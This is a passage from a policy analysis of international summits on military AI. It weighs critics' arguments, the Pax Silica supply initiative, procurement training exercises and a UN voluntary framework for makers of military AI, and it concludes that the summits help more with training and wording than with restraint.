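Ariga makes the strongest criticism of the summits, arguing that governments that want responsible use and governments that want speed no longer debate each other. They meet in different places and measure success differently. The Pentagon counts the weeks it takes to put a model into service, while diplomats spend years on a norm. The norms lose their relevance if the countries with the most advanced AI ignore them. The drop in endorsements and the American absence in Geneva support this view.

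Ariga therefore wants middle powers to work through Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the supply of chips and AI technology. Its members could make access to shared computing or joint projects conditional on common standards for testing, audits and incident reports. These conditions would affect suppliers before they finish a product, which a summit document rarely does. South Korea and the Netherlands belong to both Pax Silica and REAIM. However, as the initiative's leader, Washington would have to accept conditions on its own companies, which seems unlikely after its dispute with Anthropic.

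Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Kahn argue for continuing the summits even if the United States and China stay away. They say that most armed forces want to know how to use AI safely and effectively, and that the summits connect UN diplomats, who tend to talk about restrictions, with the people who buy and operate the systems. They also suggest having the summits take over some of the training that went with the American declaration on military AI.

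The consultations give an idea of what such training can teach. In one exercise, officials chose which guarantees to demand when buying military AI. Many wanted the supplier to hand over all maintenance after the sale, but then admitted they lacked the staff to maintain the most advanced systems. Few officials in any region voted for controls on a supplier's hidden access to the software. They might rank these controls higher now that they have seen a government switch off two models in an afternoon. A small defence ministry that works through these choices in an exercise will probably write a better contract, although nobody has measured this.

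At the A Coruña summit, UNIDIR and the UN human rights office also presented a voluntary framework for companies that make military AI. They are developing it with help from Microsoft, Hitachi America and others (UNIDIR, 2026). The framework could give buyers a common baseline for contracts if their most important suppliers adopt it.

The summits may also prepare the way for law. The Arms Trade Treaty is a precedent for using the General Assembly to get past a veto. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the treaty at a conference chaired by an Australian ambassador. A few days later the Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3. However, the United States voted for that treaty and would probably oppose one on military AI.

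The case for the summits is therefore stronger on training and wording than on restraint. They have given officials from dozens of countries a place to compare procedures and have kept terms such as traceability in an agreed text after the GGE lost them. No one has shown that the summits stopped a military from fielding a system it wanted.

The A Coruña summit ended with no indication of a fourth. RSIS suggests that a future summit should set documents aside and work on implementation. For example, each endorsing government could present a procedure it has changed, such as its rule on when a software update needs a new legal review, and the others could question it.
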